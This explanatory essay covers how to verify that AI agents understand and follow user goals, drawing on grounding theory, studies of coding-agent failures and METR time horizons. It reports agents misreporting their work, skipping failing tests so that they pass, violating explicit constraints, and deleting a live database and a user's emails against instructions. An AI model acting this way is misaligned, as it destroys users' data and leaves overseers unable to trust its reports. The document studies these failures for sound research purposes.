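# Verifying that an AI agent has understood its goal and is acting on it

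## What has to be checked between a request and a result

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can take instructions in ordinary English and write prose and code. People use agents to fix software bugs, book travel, shop and search the literature. Verifying such an agent means gathering evidence that it has understood what its user wants, that its steps serve that goal, and that the finished work meets it.

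When someone asks a chatbot how to fix a bug, they read the answer and decide what to do with it, but an agent changes the software itself. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users who delegate a task also give up much of their discretion over it. A request like "fix a piece of code" includes almost no detail about how to do it, so the agent interprets the request, plans the work, chooses the actions and decides what to tell the user afterwards.

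Economists call a version of this difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates to a person with different motives, who may withhold information or pursue a different goal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply it to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation* and say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But an agent without one can still misread the request, which can do similar damage.

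### From the wish to the result

The user wants something and says some of it. The agent interprets the words, forms a plan, acts, and reports what it did. This makes a chain of seven items (wish, words, interpretation, plan, actions, self-report, result), and something can go wrong at any link even when the others are in order.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a code repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. Any fix must be backward compatible, meaning that programs written for the old version must still work.

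- From wish to words: the user knows about the old programs and never mentions them. The task's true requirements then go beyond the stated ones, and an agent that follows every word can still break things.
- From words to reading: the requirement is there in the request, and the agent misses it.
- From reading to plan: the agent knows about the requirement but plans a change to the source code only, with no update to the tests, the small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should.
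- From plan to actions: the plan is sound, but along the way the agent removes functions that have nothing to do with the bug, or writes code that an attacker could exploit.
- From actions to self-report: the agent never ran the tests and writes that they passed.
- From actions to result: the fix works, but the code is so convoluted that reviewing it takes more time than the user has.

The silent user and the false report are additions to the example; the other failures are the ones that Bansal and colleagues list.

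All of this happens in practice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and used a language model to pick out the episodes where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass threw out claims that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two human annotators who reviewed a sample of 200 judged 93% of them genuine. The six commonest kinds of failure were these (one episode can count under several):

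| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the bug | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |

Which failures occur together is more informative than the shares. Constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session only 0.71 times as often as they would by chance. So an agent that writes correct code may well be ignoring the rules it was given, and checking the code gives little assurance that the agent followed them. By contrast, misreading the developer and going beyond the request coincided 1.39 times as often as chance predicts, and faulty code and inaccurate self-reports coincided 1.20 times as often. The last effect is modest but unhelpful, because the agent's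 reports are somewhat less reliable in the sessions where its code is bad.

These are shares of the failures that developers noticed and complained about. The data leave out misreadings that nobody caught or that a developer fixed by hand without complaining, and there is some reason to think these matter. Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure and then asked 73 experienced users to rate them. The kinds that users rated as more severe were also the ones they thought harder to notice. A user who waits for problems to become obvious will therefore tend to catch the milder ones.

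### What there is to look at

A check needs a record to work from, and several are available, though they are not equally useful. The plan is the steps the agent says it will take. The action log is the record of the agent's tool calls, the commands it uses to open a file, edit it or run a test. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did and achieved. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the agent writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software writes the action log as the calls happen. The log can therefore be used as independent evidence to check the other two. It also contains far more than the self-report, which referred to about one in eleven logged actions across 5,851 coding sessions.

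Users often see these only through the trace, the interface's display of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. A trace usually mixes logged facts with the agent's own commentary and leaves much out, so treating it as the log is a mistake.

At the start, the most important check is whether the agent's interpretation of the task matches what the user wants, and even a complete log records neither. In the repository example, the log would show that the agent opened a file, changed forty lines and ran the tests, but not whether it knew that old programs must keep working. Evidence about whether the agent understood the user has to come from some exchange between them, and the best account of how such exchanges work predates AI agents.

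### Common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, studied how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. Common ground is their term for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Grounding is the work of adding to it. In one recorded exchange they discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue, against the usual view, that Alan had only uttered a question with his first sentence, and had not managed to ask it until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

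In their model, every contribution to a conversation has these two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Both must believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so how much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. People don't repeat gossip word for word, but in a study of British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number that way more than 70% of the time. The two sides can also have different standards. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing the child long after the child is satisfied.

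Clark and Brennan also distinguish negative evidence (signs of a misunderstanding) from positive evidence (signs of understanding). A listener who raises no objection has given neither. People ordinarily want positive evidence before they move on, such as a nod or a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood.

In the repository example, the user's request is only a presentation. If the agent replies that it will fix the bug, it has acknowledged the request, much as a person does by nodding. If it starts work at once, that is a relevant next move, which between people would count as decent evidence of understanding. For an agent it is weak evidence, because the agent would begin by opening the repository, finding the faulty function and reading it whether its reading of the request was right or wrong. The agent could give much better evidence by stating, unprompted, that the old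 programs must keep working. Language models seem to do this rarely. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites 2024 work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that the models produce fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to presume common ground instead of building it.

Brennan later applied the theory to machines. In Brennan (1998), *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man called Don wants to copy two files into a directory named "public". He types one command, sees only a new prompt, and types the other. He has forgotten to create the directory, so the computer writes the first file under the name "public" and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so the system reports no error. Only Don knows what he wants, so only he could spot the mistake, and he could do so only if the system showed him how it was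 interpreting his command. A message asking whether to overwrite the file "public" would be enough, if he read it.

She concludes that error messages are not enough, because they cover only the failures that the machine can detect. She divides the handling of a command into eight states, running from not attending through receiving, recognising and interpreting to intending, acting and reporting. She wants the system to give positive evidence wherever the user could still step in, but not at every state, because that would be tedious. For a risky command, the evidence should come just before the risk. Her later states correspond fairly closely to an agent's reading of the request, plan, actions and self-report. However, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls based on a single reading, whereas Don's machine acted on one command at a time.

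### Twelve problems of communication

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI build on this theory and divide communication between user and agent into twelve challenges. Three concern what the user must convey: the goal, the preferences to respect in pursuing it, and what the agent should do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it reached the goal. The other four apply throughout: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, behaving consistently, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to take into account.

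Verification is the first of these overarching challenges, and the argument for it is the one from grounding. Stating a goal does little good if the agent misunderstands or ignores it, so users need a way to confirm what the agent took them to mean, what it plans and what it does. The researchers drew the list of challenges from their experience building agents and from earlier literature. They did not measure how often each problem occurs, and they say the list is not exhaustive. The list is most useful for showing where the demands conflict. Everything an agent displays to help users verify it also gives them more to read, and past some point they stop reading.

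### Checking the result and checking the understanding

A user can check an agent's understanding by looking at what it says and does. In this sense, an agent has understood the repository task if it can say what must stay unchanged and if it chooses correctly where a right and a wrong reading would lead to different code. This does not show that the agent has any inner experience. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean "operational alignments", and they do not suggest that agents understand as humans do. Brennan went further and reserved the term for human beings, who can be mutually aware of what they share.

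The user can check the result by running the tests on the finished work or trying an old program against the new version. Checking the agent's understanding means examining how it has interpreted the task, ideally before it changes any files. An agent can pass one of these checks and still fail the other.

An agent that doesn't know that a fix must be backward compatible may still write a compatible one, because the simplest fix leaves the old functions alone. The user then wrongly concludes that the agent understood the requirement. That mistake matters when the simplest fix for the next bug would break those functions. A result can also pass the check without achieving the user's purpose. One user in the Reddit collection asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

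Checking that an agent understood its instructions also cannot replace checking its work. Tang and colleagues attributed about 74% of constraint violations to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because causes were among the harder things to label in that study (the language model's labels matched the human experts' 72% of the time). Still, the finding suggests that agents often break rules they could have repeated back correctly.

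The main reason to check understanding early is that mistakes become harder to correct as work proceeds. Clark and Brennan observe that faults in conversation tend to snowball, so speakers do best to repair them quickly. This reasoning is even stronger for an agent. A wrong reading takes a sentence to correct before work begins, but afterwards everything the agent built on it has to be found and undone. Still, in 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, the developer lost effort or trust but the system suffered no damage, although a developer was there to object in these cases.

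Whether both checks are worthwhile depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues name two relevant properties: verifiability, or how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome, and reversibility, or how far its effects can be undone. Checking the result may well be enough if good tests exist and the user can discard the change with one command. But if the agent is going to delete a database or email a customer, checking the result comes too late to prevent harm, so the user needs to know beforehand how the agent has interpreted the request.

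## Why agents make mistakes on goals with many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, the task takes 100 steps, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent would fail almost two in three such tasks.

An agent's success depends heavily on whether it notices its own mistakes. If it catches and repairs 80% of them, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises to 82%. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls to about 14%.

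### Why errors cluster

Real errors are not independent, partly because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has agents attempt each task several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, six attempts at a task would all fail only one time in 64.

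Errors at different steps also share causes. An agent that misreads the request at the start may take a hundred competent steps towards the wrong goal. Tang and colleagues found that trouble carried over between the coding sessions they studied. After a session in which the developer had to correct the agent, the next session in the same repository went wrong 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise.

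This clustering lets more runs finish without a mistake. In the extreme case, where all the slips fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of runs finish cleanly instead of 37%. But it also makes mistakes harder to repair, because an agent that has misread the goal will check its work against the same misreading, and running it again may well produce the same failure.

The 80% repair rate above is only an illustration, but the coding sessions offer a little evidence about the real rate. Where the conversation showed how a failure ended, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases. The rate was about 20% for malformed commands, which usually produce an immediate error message. Both figures surely underestimate self-repair in general, because Tang and colleagues counted only failures that a developer objected to, and developers have no reason to object to a mistake the agent quickly fixes.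 Even so, the difference shows that agents correct themselves more often when an error message alerts them, which doesn't happen when they misunderstand the user.

### Time horizons

METR uses time horizons to measure how well agents handle longer tasks. It pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from those times. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their capabilities are getting harder to measure.

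Few people would delegate work at even odds, so the 80% and 99% horizons matter more than the 50% horizon. The simplest way to estimate them is to assume that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model, in which the 50% horizon acts as a half-life. If a model's 50% horizon is 27 hours, its chance of success on a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/27), which is 80% for tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% for tasks of about 24 minutes.

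METR's figures for older models can be used to test the assumption. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 50% horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. The table compares METR's 80% horizons with those that two models of failure would predict from the 50% horizons.

| Model | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's 80% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
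| GPT-5 | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |

Both agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate implies. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes with task length. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. Every model's k was significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6, the value used for the third column of the table.

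For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the chance of completing a task of t hours becomes 0.5^((t/27)^k). If k is 0.6, the model is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 4 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 1.4 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5 and o3 fall between the two predictions, and applying their ratios to 27 hours gives roughly five to six hours at 80% reliability.

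The 99% figure is very unreliable. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a figure 20 times smaller than METR's type of curve would, and that the data don't show which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The evidence for a falling failure rate doesn't establish that agents become safer as they work, because it covers whether they finished tasks of various lengths, not when they went wrong. The same pattern would appear if an agent nearly always managed some tasks and nearly never managed others, and GPT-5's results look a lot like this. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises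 between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. If the failure rate were constant, the thirty-minute tasks would expose the agent to 15 times as much risk.

The horizons are also rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help. But the times humans need for the tasks are uncertain too, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in them could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

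A more basic problem for someone delegating work is that METR's main task suite gives agents little opportunity to misread what anyone wants, because its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can score. METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

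*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates came from a general capability index, not METR's own runs, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Still, the gap is so large that it is unwise to treat a model's time horizon as the amount of ordinary work a user can safely hand over.

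### How tasks go wrong

A time horizon summarises how often agents fail, but not why. The reasons vary, and some have little to do with the number of steps.

The agent may misread the goal. In one session from the Tang collection, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the reader moves down the page, and called it pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that the page already had pagination. The request could be read as asking for infinite scroll, and in 44% of the misreadings in that study the developer had left an important gap in the instructions.

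Agents also ignore clear instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database that a founder's business ran on, during a freeze on all changes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) quote the agent's message afterwards, which mentioned both the freeze and the lack of permission, so the agent apparently had access to the instruction.

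In other cases the agent loses the instruction along the way. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had let an open-source agent called OpenClaw manage a test inbox for weeks, and it did well. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. She described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

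Yue's explanation involves the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once. When a long session is about to exceed it, the surrounding software may compact the session by replacing older messages with a summary. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that her main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This is her own diagnosis, but it would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, which would not have filled the window. If so, the trial run gave her almost no information about the risk of using the agent on her main inbox.

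Lost instructions seem to be much rarer than ignored ones. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of their episodes to agents failing to carry forward earlier context, and 36.5% to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. They could not determine the cause in another 27%, so the true share of lost instructions may be higher.

An agent can understand its goal and still make a faulty plan. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when the project already had one. Agents often draw conclusions about a project before they have looked at enough of it. In one of the coding sessions, a build failed with errors in specific files. The agent asserted that the files did not exist and blamed outdated settings, but the developer reran the build and got the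 same errors. Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of such wrong diagnoses to premature action.

Even a good plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. Another user complained that after they approved a plan, the agent "quietly does something else". Some departures are sensible, because an agent learns things about the files that nobody knew when it wrote the plan. The problem in this case is that the agent departed from the approved plan without telling the user.

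The opposite mistake is sticking to an approach after events have ruled it out. A developer in the coding study wanted passwordless login. The agent reconfigured the service that held the user accounts, which destroyed existing users' data. The developer angrily told the agent what it had done, but its next change would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues reasonably classify this as a violated constraint, but it is also a failure to adapt. The developer eventually recovered the system by hand and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan.

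Some agents make no progress, so they never reach an identifiable wrong step. One user reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times while stuck in a loop. The step-by-step arithmetic doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the task ends.

Other agents stop too soon. A developer asked an agent to re-verify every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it crashed because the database lacked a column it needed. The agent had stopped early and misreported the state of the work, which is worse than admitting that the work was unfinished.

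### Which failures users report

The widest survey of these failures comes from Mittal and colleagues, who gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They counted failures in how an agent handled delegated work and excluded cases where it simply lacked the ability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem. They built a first set of categories from 120 posts, then added six more after using a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. They used a language model to apply it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

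| Group | Share of failures | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Violating an instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Claiming more certainty than warranted (3.6%) |
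| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single category) |

Departure from the expected course, also in the adherence group, is the third largest category overall at 11.5%. Planning failures account for only 1.8% and failures to adapt for 0.5%. Both may be more common than that, since a user may see only the broken instruction or the wasted hours that a bad plan led to.

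Over the 18 months, the adherence group fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures, while termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger tasks, where waste is more likely. This is plausible, but because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge of complaints about runaway agents would lower the adherence share even if agents ignored instructions as often as before.

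These percentages come from complaints, and people complain about what annoys or surprises them. Two communities supplied 57% of the posts, and the posts are mainly about coding. The researchers also tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found.

Their own survey shows that the number of complaints about a failure can be a poor guide to how many people have experienced it. They recruited 73 people who often delegate to agents, gave each of them short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, and asked whether they had experienced those failures. Each category got 14 to 17 ratings. Of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, yet it makes up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures. Across all the categories, the Reddit and survey rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03).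 Unprompted memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure before they saw any scenarios.

The survey also found that people expect the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. The correlation between severity and noticeability across the categories was −0.61, but both were participants' ratings, and the study did not test whether participants could catch a failure themselves. They rated agents that bypass security controls as the most severe failure, at 4.24 out of 5, and agents that stop early at 2.35. Only about half of the ratings came from people who had experienced the failure in question, and those people judged failures less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought them plausible. The correlation therefore partly reflects what people imagine. However, people who never noticed a failure would report never having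 experienced it, so experienced users may be worse at noticing failures than their ratings suggest.

Tang and colleagues used logs instead of relying on people's memories. The logs came from 1,639 repositories where developers had published their conversations with agents, held either in a code editor or at the command line. The language model that searched these sessions flagged 29,896 possible failures. The second pass discarded nearly half of them, most often because the supposed failure depended on something outside the conversation. In addition to the six most common forms of failure, they identified a seventh, the malformed command (2.9%), such as one written for a different operating system's command line.

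The episodes usually wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust in the agent. Another 8.4% of episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, mostly to the code. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in five of those the damage reached systems outside the project. Developers did much to limit the damage. In 91% of the cases with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

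Command-line users tend to hand over broader tasks and watch the agent less closely than editor users do. Violated constraints made up 49% of episodes on the command line and 32% in editors, while faulty code made up 8% and 23%. Any damage on the command line was also more likely to be outside the code. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting may not be the cause. But one would expect this pattern if closer supervision catches ignored instructions before they lead to complaints.

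The two studies agree on much despite their different methods. Violated instructions rank first in the coding sessions and second on Reddit, and false or inaccurate reports rank third in both, if the Reddit failures are counted by group. Running on without progress ranks first on Reddit but has no category of its own in the coding study, probably because that study counted a failure only when a developer objected to something specific the agent did or said. An agent that runs overnight without progress gives the developer little to reply to.

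The share of adherence failures fell on Reddit, while the share of violated constraints rose in the coding sessions over much the same period, but these findings can both be true. Tang and colleagues found that failures of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, and that faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share of the remaining failures. Violated constraints could therefore have become rarer while making up more of the total. To settle the matter, we would need to know how many instructions agents received and how many they broke, and neither study has those counts.

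## Incomplete instructions and when an agent should infer or ask

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks an agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the money has usually gone through and only the confirmation has been lost, so an agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for will charge customers twice.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, use this example to distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are what the user asked for, here a retry. The true requirements are what the task needs, including charging for each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones. They start as a copy of the instruction and should change as the agent reads files and runs experiments.

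The shop owner could not have stated the missing requirement, because they didn't know that the payments were going through. In the earlier repository example, the user knew about the old programs but never mentioned them, so asking could have brought them to light. If the agent asks the shop owner whether the retry needs to handle anything else, the owner will sincerely say no, and the agent can find the problem only in the project's records. An agent usually can't tell in advance which kind of gap it faces, which is a good reason to look before asking when looking takes little effort. An agent that has read the logs can also ask a much better question, such as what to do about customers who have already paid twice.

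Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these before the user stated them. The paper describes these as inferable from the project, but the annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as errors from the agent's own attempts, so the agent could not have known all of them at the start. The other 48% presumably had to come from the user.

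### How well agents infer what a task needs

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure how well agents infer requirements that the user doesn't know about. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that a program can check. An agent can discover all five from the code, the records or its own experiments before submitting any work. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. A language model plays the user and answers using only what such a user would plausibly know. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user replies "I do not know" and tells the agent to look in the project.

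With full instructions, the eight frontier models in the study completed 61% to 83% of the tasks on their first attempt. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol went from 64% to 11%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best on the partial instructions, went from 81% to 28%. The drop is steeper because a task counts as a success only if the work meets all five requirements, but the share of requirements met still fell by 23 to 43 points.

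These losses occurred even though the prompt told the agents to treat the user's messages as evidence and to investigate the project. On the first attempt, agents given this prompt met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents told to carry out the instruction literally. The benefit over an ordinary prompt is probably smaller, because the literal agents were also told not to infer anything from the project's records, an instruction few users would give.

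Feedback also helped, but less than full instructions did. Each agent could submit its work up to four times, and after a failed attempt the simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a double charge. By the fourth attempt, success rates had risen to between 23% and 63%, still 16 to 47 percentage points below what the same models achieved in one attempt with full instructions. The models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after. They did not fix the remaining 40% on either attempt, although they met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when they had full instructions.

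A complaint describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the user reported that a network connection stayed open after a response ended. The rule was that the program must close the connection exactly once, whether the response finishes or fails, or the program abandons it halfway. An agent can fix only the reported case, write a test for it, and see the test pass while the program still breaks the rule in other cases.

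The researchers also tested a plan mode on three of the models. In this mode, the agent investigated the project with its editing tools switched off, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. Plan mode lowered the success rate for two of the models and didn't raise it for the third. Agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task.

An audit of 100 failed episodes suggests why extra structure did so little. In 72 of them, the main problem was how the agent handled evidence about the requirements:

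- In 25, it made up its own rule where the project documented a different one.
- In 21, a run that the agent itself had started printed the violation, and the agent never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and missed the general rule.
- In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

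Another 24 episodes, most of them from small models, broke down entirely, for example into endless repetition. In the last four, a repair broke something that had worked. The 21 cases are the most discouraging because the agent had looked in the right place and had the evidence available, so it is not clear that more time to explore would have helped.

Agents did better when breaking a requirement made something visibly fail. On the software tasks, agents with partial instructions met 56% to 81% as many requirements as they did with full instructions. On the research tasks, they met only 30% to 66% as many. Research instructions might leave out the range of measurements or the choice of controls, and a study with the wrong controls runs without an error message.

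TiGanEval is deliberately harsh. Its simulated user knows little, so asking helps little. Unlike a real project, it also guarantees that every missing requirement can be found. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail on ordinary requests, but they do show that an agent can be good at carrying out complete instructions and still be poor at noticing what incomplete ones leave out.

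### When a question is worth asking

If the user probably does know the answer, the agent has to decide whether to ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this as a comparison of expected utilities. Mixed initiative means that either the user or the program can take the next step. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or prepare an appointment without asking. Each option has one value if the user wants to schedule something and another if they don't, and its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

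Suppose that doing the right thing without asking is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.75 whatever the user wants. LookOut should then do nothing when *p* is below 25%, ask between 25% and 75%, and act above 75%. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, it should ask only between 40% and 60%. Horvitz also had LookOut delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message, so it waited longer after long messages.

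Someone who delegates a task has already asked for action, so the agent can rarely do nothing. It must either act on the most likely reading of the instructions or ask first. Suppose that reading has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an error would take 60 minutes to redo. The expected rework from acting at once is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so a question that takes 5 minutes is worth asking. If the chance of error is 5%, the expected rework is only 3 minutes, and the agent should go ahead. Asking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 5/60, or about 8%.

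This rule is a good start, but it leaves out several things that matter in practice. Some mistakes take far longer than an hour to fix. If a wrong reading would destroy data that takes 100 hours to rebuild, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that mistake means an average of 6 minutes of rework, which is enough to justify asking. If nobody could rebuild the data, the loss can't be measured in minutes of rework, and it makes sense to require the user's approval however confident the agent is.

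The rule also assumes that the agent's estimate is right. An agent that puts the chance of error at 5% when it is really 30% will skip the question and lose 13 minutes on average. An answer may also fail to resolve the doubt. If it has only a one in four chance of doing so, it saves 4.5 of the expected 18 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking. The burden of a question also grows with repetition, because users find the tenth interruption of the afternoon more annoying than the first and may start answering carelessly.

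Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the comparison into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It calculates the expected value of the best action now, then simulates possible answers to a question and calculates the expected value of the best action once it has an answer. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the burden on the user. So a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is. For example, an agent booking a flight has no reason to ask which airline the user prefers if only one flight fits their dates.

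A common alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold such as 90%, ignores the stakes. One of their experiments mixed an animal-guessing game with medical diagnosis. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess, so the same level of doubt justified more questions about the patient. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking a question, their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It still relies on the model's own probabilities, so it does not protect against an agent that is confidently wrong.

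Sometimes an agent can find out what the user wants more quickly by acting than by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to cases where the user can correct the agent afterwards. If the agent can show a rough draft and a wrong reading takes two minutes to correct, a 30% chance of error loses less than a minute on average, so the 5-minute question is no longer worth asking. In the paper's experiments on ambiguous questions, the method often chose not to ask. This reasoning holds only if the user notices the mistake, and the shop owner would see nothing to correct in a working retry button. The simulated users in the experiments, by contrast, knew exactly what they wanted.

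The method also did well where the agent couldn't count on corrections. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning agents did worse, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. So raising an agent's reasoning effort is probably not a reliable way to get it to check its assumptions.

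### When the answer needs to arrive

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value as the agent works. They ran four models on 84 tasks with missing information from three benchmarks, for more than 6,000 runs in all. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message with the missing information at a set point, such as after 10% or 50% of the actions the model typically needed with full instructions. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one.

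For two of the benchmarks, the table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. "Goal" means the instruction left out what the agent should produce, and "input" means it left out which data or source to use.

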